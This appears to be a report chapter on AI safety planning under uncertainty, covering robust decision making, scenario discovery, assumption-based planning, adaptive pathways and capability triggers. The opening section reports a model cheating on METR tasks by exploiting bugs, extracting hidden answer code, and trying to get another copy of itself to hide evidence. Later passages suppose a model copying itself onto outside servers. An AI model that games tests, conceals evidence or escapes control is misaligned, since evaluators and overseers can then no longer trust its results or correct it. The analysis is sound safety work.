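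METR (2026) could not get one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June. The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

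| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule gives the lowest, 11.3 hours, which may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

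The tasks are also too short. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, testers can't tell where it would start to fail. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to establish how long each one takes a skilled person. A 270-hour task would take that person nearly seven working weeks, and the horizon has been doubling in a matter of months.

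METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but METR was using the trend in place of the measurement that should have tested it. If Sol had jumped well ahead of the trend, an assessor reasoning this way could easily have missed it.

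METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents of cheating and concealment, including one in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. This suggested to METR that more dangerous tendencies would have been noticed too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

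Undetected failures weaken any safety estimate based on a clean record. If observers catch only one failure in ten, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a recorded failure rises from 3/n to 30/n. If each new model hides its failures better than the last, the records will look cleaner with each generation but provide weaker evidence of safety.

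## Testing an assurance plan against many possible futures

METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how weak a safety judgement becomes when it depends on a forecast nobody can check. Planners in other fields have met the same problem, and some now ask in which futures their plan would fail, and whether another plan would fail in fewer, rather than which future is most likely.

The approach grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force was still weeks away and everyone knew what forces each side had. Sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, and the sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

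Exploratory modelling is one answer to the sceptics. A predictive model combines what people know into a single best account that stands in for the real world. When no one can validate such an account, analysts can still run a model thousands of times with different assumptions and see what follows from each. They learn from the pattern across all the runs and don't treat any single run as a forecast.

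### How Robust Decision Making works

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a procedure for using such a model to choose a plan. A plan is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions.

Suppose a regulator has to decide how to oversee a company's frontier models for the next five years. The procedure would go like this:

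1. The regulator, the company and other affected people draw up four lists. Uncertainties are things the regulator can't control, such as how often the company updates its models and how often tests miss a skill that a model conceals. Options are the things it can do. Relationships connect options and uncertainties to results, usually in a computer model. Measures, such as serious incidents and money spent, show how good or bad a result is.
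2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which an option misses its goals.
4. They show the regulator what it would give up by choosing one option over another.
5. Everyone revises the options, often by adding an action to take if a warning sign appears, and the analysts test them again.

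Robust decision making (RDM) starts with the options, so people can compare plans even when they disagree about how likely each future is. In conventional analysis, they would first try to agree on those likelihoods.

Climate analysts used an early version to study whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they used it to generate 1,611 futures. Although all of these reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

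A tax combined with subsidies had lower regret (defined below; lower is better) than a tax alone, except where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily without help. The analysts had reached this conclusion by looking at only six of the 30 inputs, so they used a search algorithm to look for counterexamples among the rest and found none.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes later work on water planning and climate policy. In the Colorado River basin, RDM helped parties with competing interests agree on where their water supply was vulnerable. There is much less evidence on whether people who use RDM make better decisions. Many organisations also cannot afford to build the model it needs.

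### Regret in three futures

Some futures are harsh whatever anyone does, so analysts need a fair way to compare a plan's results across them. They can use regret, which is how much worse the plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there.

Suppose the regulator can audit the company once a year, monitor its systems continuously, or delay new releases until the evidence improves. The losses below are invented and combine harm and cost in arbitrary units. The regret is in brackets.

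| Plan | Models change slowly | Models change every month | Models conceal dangerous skills | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 1 (0) | 9 (5) | 10 (4) | 10 | 5 |
| Continuous monitoring | 3 (2) | 4 (0) | 7 (1) | 7 | 2 |
| Delay | 6 (5) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) | 6 | 5 |

If models change every month, monitoring is the best plan and loses 4. An annual audit loses 9, so its regret in that future is 5.

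A regulator who wants the smallest maximum regret chooses monitoring, which is never more than 2 units worse than the best plan. A regulator who wants the best worst case chooses delay, which never loses more than 6 units. The two regulators agree on every number in the table but disagree about which mistakes matter, so more research into these three futures would not lead them to the same choice.

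The worst-case rule considers only the largest loss under each plan. Delay wins by one unit, and the 3 extra units it loses when models change slowly don't affect the result. Regret counts only the losses that a better plan would have avoided. Even the best plan loses 6 units if models conceal dangerous skills, so monitoring, which loses 7, has a regret of only 1 in that case.

The better rule depends on what the units stand for. If a loss of 7 is a slightly larger repair bill than a loss of 6, it seems odd to risk 3 units elsewhere to avoid it. If the loss of 7 includes an irreversible loss of control, the regulator may reasonably refuse to risk it at all. In that case the scale is wrong, because it counts an irreversible disaster as only one unit worse.

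The regulator can also calculate how likely a future must be before it changes the choice. Delay has a lower average loss than monitoring only if the chance of concealed skills is greater than the chance of monthly change plus three times the chance of slow change, so concealment must be more likely than not. Two people who put the chance of concealment at 5% and 40% can therefore agree that monitoring is better than delay.

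### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Testing a plan against thousands of futures produces too many results to read from a table. Scenario discovery uses statistical algorithms to find a few simple conditions that distinguish the futures in which the plan fails. Coverage is the share of all failures that meet these conditions. Density is the share of futures meeting these conditions in which the plan fails.

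In a hypothetical test of 1,000 runs, a plan that relies on continuous monitoring fails in 200. In 150 of the runs, the company updates its models weekly and the monitor misses more than a tenth of dangerous actions. The plan fails in 120 of those 150. Coverage, the share of all failures that occur under these two conditions, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Density, the share of runs under these conditions that fail, is 120 out of 150, or 80%. The plan also fails in 80 of the other 850 runs, or about 9%, and those failures need some other explanation.

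Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, an online guide, adds that the description should be easy to understand, which usually means using few conditions, although extra conditions can raise the density. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box containing every run. It repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box.

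The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies this algorithm to 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it restricts six inputs, which would be hard to explain to a minister. To check whether such a box arose by chance, analysts can repeat the search on different samples of the runs.

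Scenario discovery can identify an assurance plan's load-bearing assumptions, which are those whose failure would make the plan fail. For example, "monitoring is enough" might become "monitoring is usually enough, unless updates are weekly and the monitor misses more than a tenth of dangerous actions". Someone can then track the update frequency and the monitor's miss rate.

Testing a plan this way also reduces how much planners need to forecast. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives the example of Boston's reservoirs. Analysts began with the existing system and the goal of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability in any year. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the system to miss that goal. Climate scientists then only had to judge whether the future climate would be too dry, rather than forecast Boston's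 weather in detail.

Helgeson cautions that "too dry" covers any shortfall, from slight to severe. A description of the futures in which an AI safety plan fails could likewise group minor breaches with catastrophes, so analysts would need to run a separate search for each level of harm.

### The automated-vehicle study

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used exploratory modelling to study how safe automated vehicles should be before consumers can use them. They compared three policies for the United States, which would allow the vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

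Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, set out what a user of their model has to supply:

- how much driving would grow without automated vehicles, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change;
- when automated vehicles arrive, how far they spread and whether they lead people to travel more;
- how safe they are at first and later on, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

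The model predicts none of these. It takes the user's assumptions and calculates yearly deaths with and without automated vehicles.

The researchers examined 500 futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the possible saving as thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30. In some futures, waiting cost more than half a million. RAND worked through two examples:

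| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Vehicles become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| They account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. RAND emphasises that vehicles learn from driving, so early use makes them safer sooner. In these examples, however, late introduction delays near-perfect safety by only five years, while it delays the start of replacing human drivers by twenty.

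The general result still depends heavily on how developers learn. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting could at best lead to about as many deaths as early introduction. That would require rapid improvement without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Their conclusion would be weaker if developers could learn most of what they need from simulators and small test fleets.

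The permissive policy also requires someone to know that a vehicle is 10% safer than a human driver, but even showing that it is no worse takes an enormous amount of driving. RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to tell when a vehicle had reached a given level of safety. If regulators approved a vehicle that was more dangerous than a human driver, introducing it early would cause additional deaths until someone noticed.

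No input on the model's published list connects crashes with later sales, either. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between the extremes. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

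Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association expected the vehicles to reduce crashes but called the analysis "deeply speculative", pointing to the lack of agreement on how to measure their safety (Medical Xpress, 2017). Other critics argue that focusing on net deaths is a mistake, because nobody can measure them accurately early in deployment and public acceptance also depends on other things.

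Automated driving has not followed either of RAND's examples. According to Carrier Management (2026), cars that drive themselves in certain conditions, with a person ready to take over, are still very rare, and no car can drive itself in all conditions. Driverless taxis have spread in a few cities instead. IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, cites company figures showing that Waymo's driverless taxis covered about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, roughly 84,000 times as many.

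Outsiders can count reported crashes but still cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies' automated driving systems. Federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving these systems since 2021, but Carrier Management notes that the regulators intended the database mainly for tracking defects and enforcing recalls. According to IIHS, no national rule makes companies report their mileage, and companies other than Waymo publish little or none of it. Even perfect records would not fully test RAND's claim, because the claim compares the path a country took with one it did not take.

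### Attempts to apply the method to AI

A series on the Effective Altruism Forum introduced these methods to AI governance researchers and proposed simulating the social and technical systems around AI. Another proposal is for an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures and that policy groups could adapt to test their own plans. Nobody appears to have published a full exploratory model of AI governance with results, so AI has no equivalent of the 500 vehicle futures.

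The closest attempt is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026). They ask what a government must be able to do whichever AI crisis arrives. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In capability-based planning, which defence and emergency agencies already use, planners instead start from a varied set of crises and look for abilities that would help in many of them.

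The search for scenarios covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, threats that combine AI with biology, and threats that combine AI with cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no features were chosen for each kind, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether a person has to approve the decisive action. The search was for scenarios to fill the eight possible combinations of these features, and it was meant to produce variety regardless of how likely each scenario was.

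They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. A rater judges whether a scenario requires the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules without collecting new ratings.

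This is RDM with human judgement in place of a simulation, so it cannot reveal interactions that the raters have not imagined. It is also only a pilot, in which the team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, although eight combinations for each of four kinds of crisis would make 32.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirms this result, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. But most of the rules accept any capability that is at least partly effective, so similar rankings could be expected. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing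 a deployed model in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

Under their "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it helps at least partly and avoids severe side effects. This does not measure regret as defined above, because it involves no comparison with the best alternative. A capability could pass in every scenario while using money that would have done more good elsewhere.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail. The gap between the capabilities required and those a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. These figures are illustrative, and their specific ranking is tentative.

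Completing the matrix would take 1,820 assessments from each full set of raters, even with 28 scenarios. The paper reports trying language models as raters, but says that someone must first check them against human experts. The method shows what governments would need, but not what any particular government already has or when it should invest in more.

### Objections to the method

The choice of which futures to include can bias a count that looks neutral. In the example of 1,000 runs, monitoring failed 200 times. If the analysts widen the range of one input, adding 1,000 runs in which the plan always works, the failure share drops from 20% to 10%, although nothing in the world has changed. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios that US emergency planners once used involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They accept that the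 make-up of their own library also acts as a hidden set of weights.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robustness seems a sensible goal only because people implicitly rely on probabilities of this kind. If so, the method depends on probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. The best reply is to state the probabilities openly at the end, as with the finding that delay beats monitoring on average only if concealment is more likely than not. Stating them doesn't account for futures that nobody included, and testing a plan against five hundred futures offers little protection against a mistake they all share.

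Political behaviour is an obvious candidate for such a mistake, because companies and governments respond to rules, whereas a river does not respond to a flood plan. The climate study made two simple assumptions about politics: the government would not let the carbon tax rise faster than the measured cost of emissions, and it would cut the tax back to its starting level in a recession. The study did not examine whether a later legislature would abandon the plan.

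Testing a plan for AI would require more complicated assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals, so analysts can't model one company's pause without modelling the others. They could model companies behaving in several ways, including complying honestly, gaming the tests and moving abroad, and check whether a plan works in each case. They would not learn which behaviour to expect, but they could reject a plan that works only if every company complies honestly.

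Philosophers also dispute how to choose between plans once the runs are finished. The usual rules give different answers even for the three plans in the regret table:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss | Delay |
| Smallest maximum regret | Monitoring |
| Smallest average loss if all three futures are equally likely | Monitoring |
| Acceptable loss (5 or less) in the most futures | Monitoring |
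| Acceptable loss (6 or less) in the most futures | Delay |
| Weighted mix of a plan's best and worst cases | Delay if the best case gets less than a third of the weight, audit if it gets more than 60%, otherwise monitoring |

RDM analysts often look for plans that are good enough in as many futures as possible, which is called satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad question whether there is enough reason to satisfice when one could optimise and still take robustness into account. A practical difficulty is that the choice can depend on the threshold for "good enough". In the table, raising it from 5 to 6 changes which plan is chosen.

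A stranger weakness of maximum regret is that adding a bad option can change which of the other options ranks first. Suppose someone adds a permanent ban to the regulator's options, with losses of 20, 20 and 1 in the three futures. The ban itself ranks poorly under the regret rule. But it has the lowest loss in the third future, where models conceal dangerous skills, so the regret of monitoring in that future rises from 1 to 6 and the regret of delay rises from 0 to 5. Delay now has the smallest maximum regret. A company or official could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a plan that no one intends to carry out.

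Defenders of RDM can reply that it is not meant to make the choice. Helgeson observes that methods of this kind often have no discernible decision rule, and argues that they mainly help people structure a decision by working out which futures and options to consider. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* similarly asks whether RDM is a new criterion for right decisions. If RDM only structures decisions, the dispute over rules is less of a problem for it, but a developer can't cite the procedure as proof that a release is safe. The developer could use the futures in which its plan fails to define the scope of its safety case, but would still have to show that the system will stay within that scope.

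## Plans that change when agreed warning signs appear

A regulator that relies on continuous monitoring can track how often an AI company updates its models and how many dangerous actions the monitor misses, and decide in advance what to do if either figure gets worse. A signpost is a quantity that planners watch for change, and a trigger is the value at which an agreed action starts. Military planners began using signposts in the late 1980s, and flood planners built triggers into long-term plans about twenty years later. AI companies now rely on triggers in their safety frameworks, although some of the model abilities they track may double within months.

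### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s, the US Army was trying to plan 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future. RAND researchers proposed starting from the plan instead and asking what it took for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones.
2. Find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could break them.
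3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses a dinner date to explain the difference between shaping and hedging. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. Hedging actions are usually harder to think of because planners have to imagine that the assumption has failed.

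The regulator could apply the method to its monitoring plan like this:

| Load-bearing assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least nine in ten dangerous actions | A new model hides them better | Share of planted attacks missed each month | Pay for better monitoring tools | Keep the previous model ready to replace the new one |
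| The company updates its models less than once a week | A rival starts updating daily | Number of updates each month | Require notice before each update | Train extra reviewers now |

To find out what might change, the researchers used the Delphi method of questioning experts in rounds. Sixteen specialists started and 14 finished. Each had to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep and advising the Army after asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed what they thought could change. An AI regulator could run the same exercise with a much shorter period than 30 years.

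Keeping only the most likely changes is risky. The Army, for example, had assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for this to end, such as European governments asking the troops to leave. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible, but it happened. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise against shortening the list of possible changes too soon.

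Signposts also have to be clear. This was fairly easy for weapons, because a country usually demonstrates a new technology some time before its forces can use it. It was much harder to define a clear signpost for the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, since neither one peacekeeping mission nor seven would settle the question. AI developers face both cases. A model either completes a particular hacking task or it doesn't, but no single event marks the point at which people can no longer supervise AI research.

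Planners can sometimes find a clear sign of political change. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field, assuming that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally limited Soviet supplies to 35% of their market, and better relations could end that limit. Shell's planners identified people who might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist. In 1985 Gorbachev brought that economist to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues presume that Shell then followed its prepared plan, but their source gave no details.

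There is little evidence that the method improves results. Dewar and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a planning method works without running a competing plan alongside it, so they settle for asking whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed this out in late 2000, too late for the company to do much about it, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn.

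### Adaptive pathways

Assumption-Based Planning gives planners little help with the order and timing of their actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines a method descended from Assumption-Based Planning with a way of mapping sequences of actions. It relies on adaptation tipping points, the conditions under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when such a condition is met is the action's sell-by date. Planners can often agree on the condition while disagreeing about the date. For example, a dike built for one metre of sea-level rise stops being adequate at one metre, whether that happens in 2070 or 2130.

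Planners first define success and use many simulated futures to estimate how long each action will achieve it. They then join actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one is no longer enough. After choosing a few preferred pathways, they set signposts and triggers. They start only the actions needed now and those that keep later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate this with a map that looks like an underground railway map. In their invented example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to one of four actions. Actions A and D each work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B lasts only about five years before planners have to switch again. Action C lasts the century unless one particular scenario comes true, in which case planners can still switch to another action. A scorecard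 beside the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible pathways, since the safest may also be the most expensive.

The researchers tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with water during droughts. They defined success as no floods, no harm to nature, and enough fresh water for a century, with shortages at most about once in ten years. The existing plan looked adequate for about 30 years, and improvements would add about ten more.

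The exercise also showed how one choice can rule out another. To prevent floods as the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise too and build higher dikes, or install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. The second option would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers letting anyone download a model, because it could never withdraw every copy. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions, including change at a steady rate, and offer the case only as an illustration.

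*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers. Of these, 18 identified indicators to monitor and 13 set values for starting an action, mostly to generate pathways in computer models. Few organisations have fully carried out a pathway. The review attributes this to planning rules that assume a fixed plan, officials who do not want to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits combined with short political cycles. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies did not say specifically how they would meet their legal duties. Courts could likewise reject an AI regulator's plan if it promised only to decide later.

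People affected by a plan may also have good reasons to reject gradual steps. In New Zealand's Hutt Valley, residents asked for a large, immediate change that would move people away from the river, because the money was available then and might not be later. The review still concludes that adaptive planning has given decision-makers more confidence and widened the options they consider. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be, because creators of the method helped write the review and it draws partly on its writers' own experience.

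### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan for tidal flooding is one of the longest-running examples. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012 and a major update in 2023. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) divides the estuary into 23 areas and explains how to manage the risk in each. The plan sets required heights for flood defences in each phase. The agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), reports on ten indicators. It uses sea level to judge when to raise defences and when to build major ones, such as a new Thames Barrier (the movable gates that keep high tides out of London).

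The Thames Barrier can stop being adequate before the sea is high enough to go over it. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, operators will have to close it more often as the sea rises. If they close it too often, engineers cannot maintain it properly and it may become less reliable. Frequent closures would also harm water quality upstream and obstruct ships. Raising the walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for higher tides, which would keep the Barrier adequate for longer.

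The date depends on how fast the sea rises. Hatchwell (2021), summarising the Agency's ten-year review in a local magazine, gives an average rise of 3.6 mm a year since 1990, up from an earlier trend of 1.4 mm, and a projected rise of 1.15 metres at Southend by 2100. Even counting from 1990, 3.6 mm a year would add only about 40 cm by then, so the projection depends on the sea rising much faster in future. A wall with 40 cm to spare would last 111 years at 3.6 mm a year but only 40 years at 10 mm. If raising the wall takes 20 years, work has to start when about 7 cm is left at the slower rate, or 20 cm at the faster one.

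The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a fixed timetable, with monitoring every five years and a review of the whole plan every ten. The Agency also tracks population, property, wildlife habitat, the condition of defences and changes in government policy. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* summarises the 2021 findings, which included problems that a sea-level gauge alone would have missed. Defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change, and the Agency needed to understand the Thames Barrier's closures better.

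The revised plan corrected mistakes as well as updating forecasts. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the projected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 fell from 1,200 hectares to 598. Partners had also complained that they did not know who was responsible for what, so the new plan lists who must deliver each outcome. This is good evidence that a public body can keep monitoring and revising a plan for more than a decade, but the Agency has not yet had to switch to a new barrier, the plan's most expensive change.

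### Capability thresholds as triggers

Frontier safety frameworks use the same structure. The company watches for dangerous abilities, and the tipping point is the level at which its current safeguards are no longer adequate. It then has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the thresholds in several frameworks as adaptive triggers. Anthropic calls its levels AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

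In Mengesha's account, the three frameworks set out similar ways of monitoring models and making decisions. Each company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, uses red-teamers, and monitors models after release. Named bodies make the decisions using documents such as capability reports and safety cases. Mengesha says all three companies firmly commit to halting or withholding a release if safeguards are missing. This overstates Anthropic's commitment, because its current policy makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals do. He also cites an older Anthropic policy and, for Google DeepMind, a document by Meta, so his account is more reliable on the general structure than on each company's current terms.

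OpenAI's cyber thresholds show how little time can pass between two triggers. The company first treated a model as High in cyber capability, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). Just under seven months later, *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. If safeguards for the Critical level had taken a year to build, the company would have had to start on them before the High trigger to have them ready in time.

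The frameworks differ from the Thames plan because an AI company has a commercial interest in its test results, while the Environment Agency has no such interest in the sea level. The company usually chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and it loses money if it has to delay a release.

Mengesha criticises the frameworks for treating each hazard separately and focusing mainly on the company itself. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. He finds that the frameworks have no explicit triggers or responses for such cases, and he wants some triggers to be based on external measures of harm to society.

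### How early a trigger has to come

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. For a steadily rising sea, planners multiply the yearly rise by the number of years they need. For a quantity that keeps doubling, they have to divide. If the response takes L months and the quantity doubles every D months, the quantity will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be no higher than:

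limit × 2^(−L/D)

The table gives the highest safe trigger as a percentage of the limit.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 6% |

Suppose a developer decides that its safeguards are adequate only for models with a time horizon below 40 hours, and that better safeguards would take six months to build. To finish them in time, it would have to start when the time horizon reaches 22 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, 14 hours if it doubles every four months, and just under 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

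Those doubling times all come from work on METR's time horizon. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 is about seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 but 131 days for the period since 2023, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting year. METR later corrected its modelling, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, so it should lengthen the 89 days only modestly. The four-month figure comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which makes it hard to tell whether any of these rates still holds.

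If the developer underestimates the growth rate, the model can pass the limit before the safeguards are ready. If the developer assumes a doubling time of seven months and sets the trigger at 55% of the limit, but the true doubling time is four months, the model reaches the limit about three and a half months after the trigger and is 56% over it by the time the safeguards are ready. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would be at more than twice the limit by then.

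The response time also has to include the wait for the next measurement. Suppose a company tests only finished models and finishes one every six months, while the horizon doubles every four months. Each model then has 2.8 times the horizon of the one before. If the trigger is set at 35% of the limit, a model just below it could be followed by one at 99%, and the company would learn that it had passed the trigger with almost no time left to respond. Adding the six months between tests to the six months of work lowers the trigger to 13%. More frequent tests, including tests during training, would allow a higher trigger.

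Measurement error can use up the remaining margin. METR's usual scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range up to 40 hours. The top of that range is about 3.5 times the central figure, or nearly two doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a developer who relied on the central figure could respond seven months late. Comparing the top of the range with the trigger would be safer, even though the developer would then have to respond sooner.

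The formula also assumes that the dangerous ability grows smoothly and in step with the quantity being watched. Skill at designing a pathogen might grow at a different rate from skill at long coding tasks, or appear suddenly in a new model. A trigger based on the time horizon would then give a developer no warning, however low it was set.

### A registry of responses

Even a well-timed trigger may not help if other organisations don't know what will happen when a company reaches it. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. A panel of independent experts with rotating membership would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating:

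- the threshold at which they would act;
- what they would do;
- what money, staff or equipment they have committed to it.

The filings would be dated and in a standard form so that the authority could compare them and look for gaps and overlaps. Participants would rehearse the scenarios in regular tabletop exercises, in which they talk through their decisions without touching live systems. The authority would update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the responses, which may contain sensitive information.

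Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut them down, the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government agency plans to wait for a confirmed report from the developer. But the developer cannot confirm anything without records that the provider will not release. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but together they leave the servers running. A reviewer who compared the filed plans could find this problem before an emergency.

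A registry could also show how companies' promises interact. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If several companies had such a clause, one developer doing this could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

Mengesha draws on arrangements in other fields:

- In the United States, a designated agency for each critical infrastructure sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels.
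- The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that people do not have to argue about terms during an emergency.

These are precedents for parts of the registry, but they don't show that the whole would work. People built the earlier arrangements over decades and learned from accidents. Mengesha thinks this approach may be too slow or too dangerous for AI. He acknowledges that even under the health regulations, countries' ability to respond lags behind their formal commitments.

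He also concedes that companies have reason to avoid such a scheme. Everyone benefits from better preparation, but the companies that slow down or pay for standby capacity bear most of the cost. Vague plans also give companies more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they reached their own trigger and failed to act.

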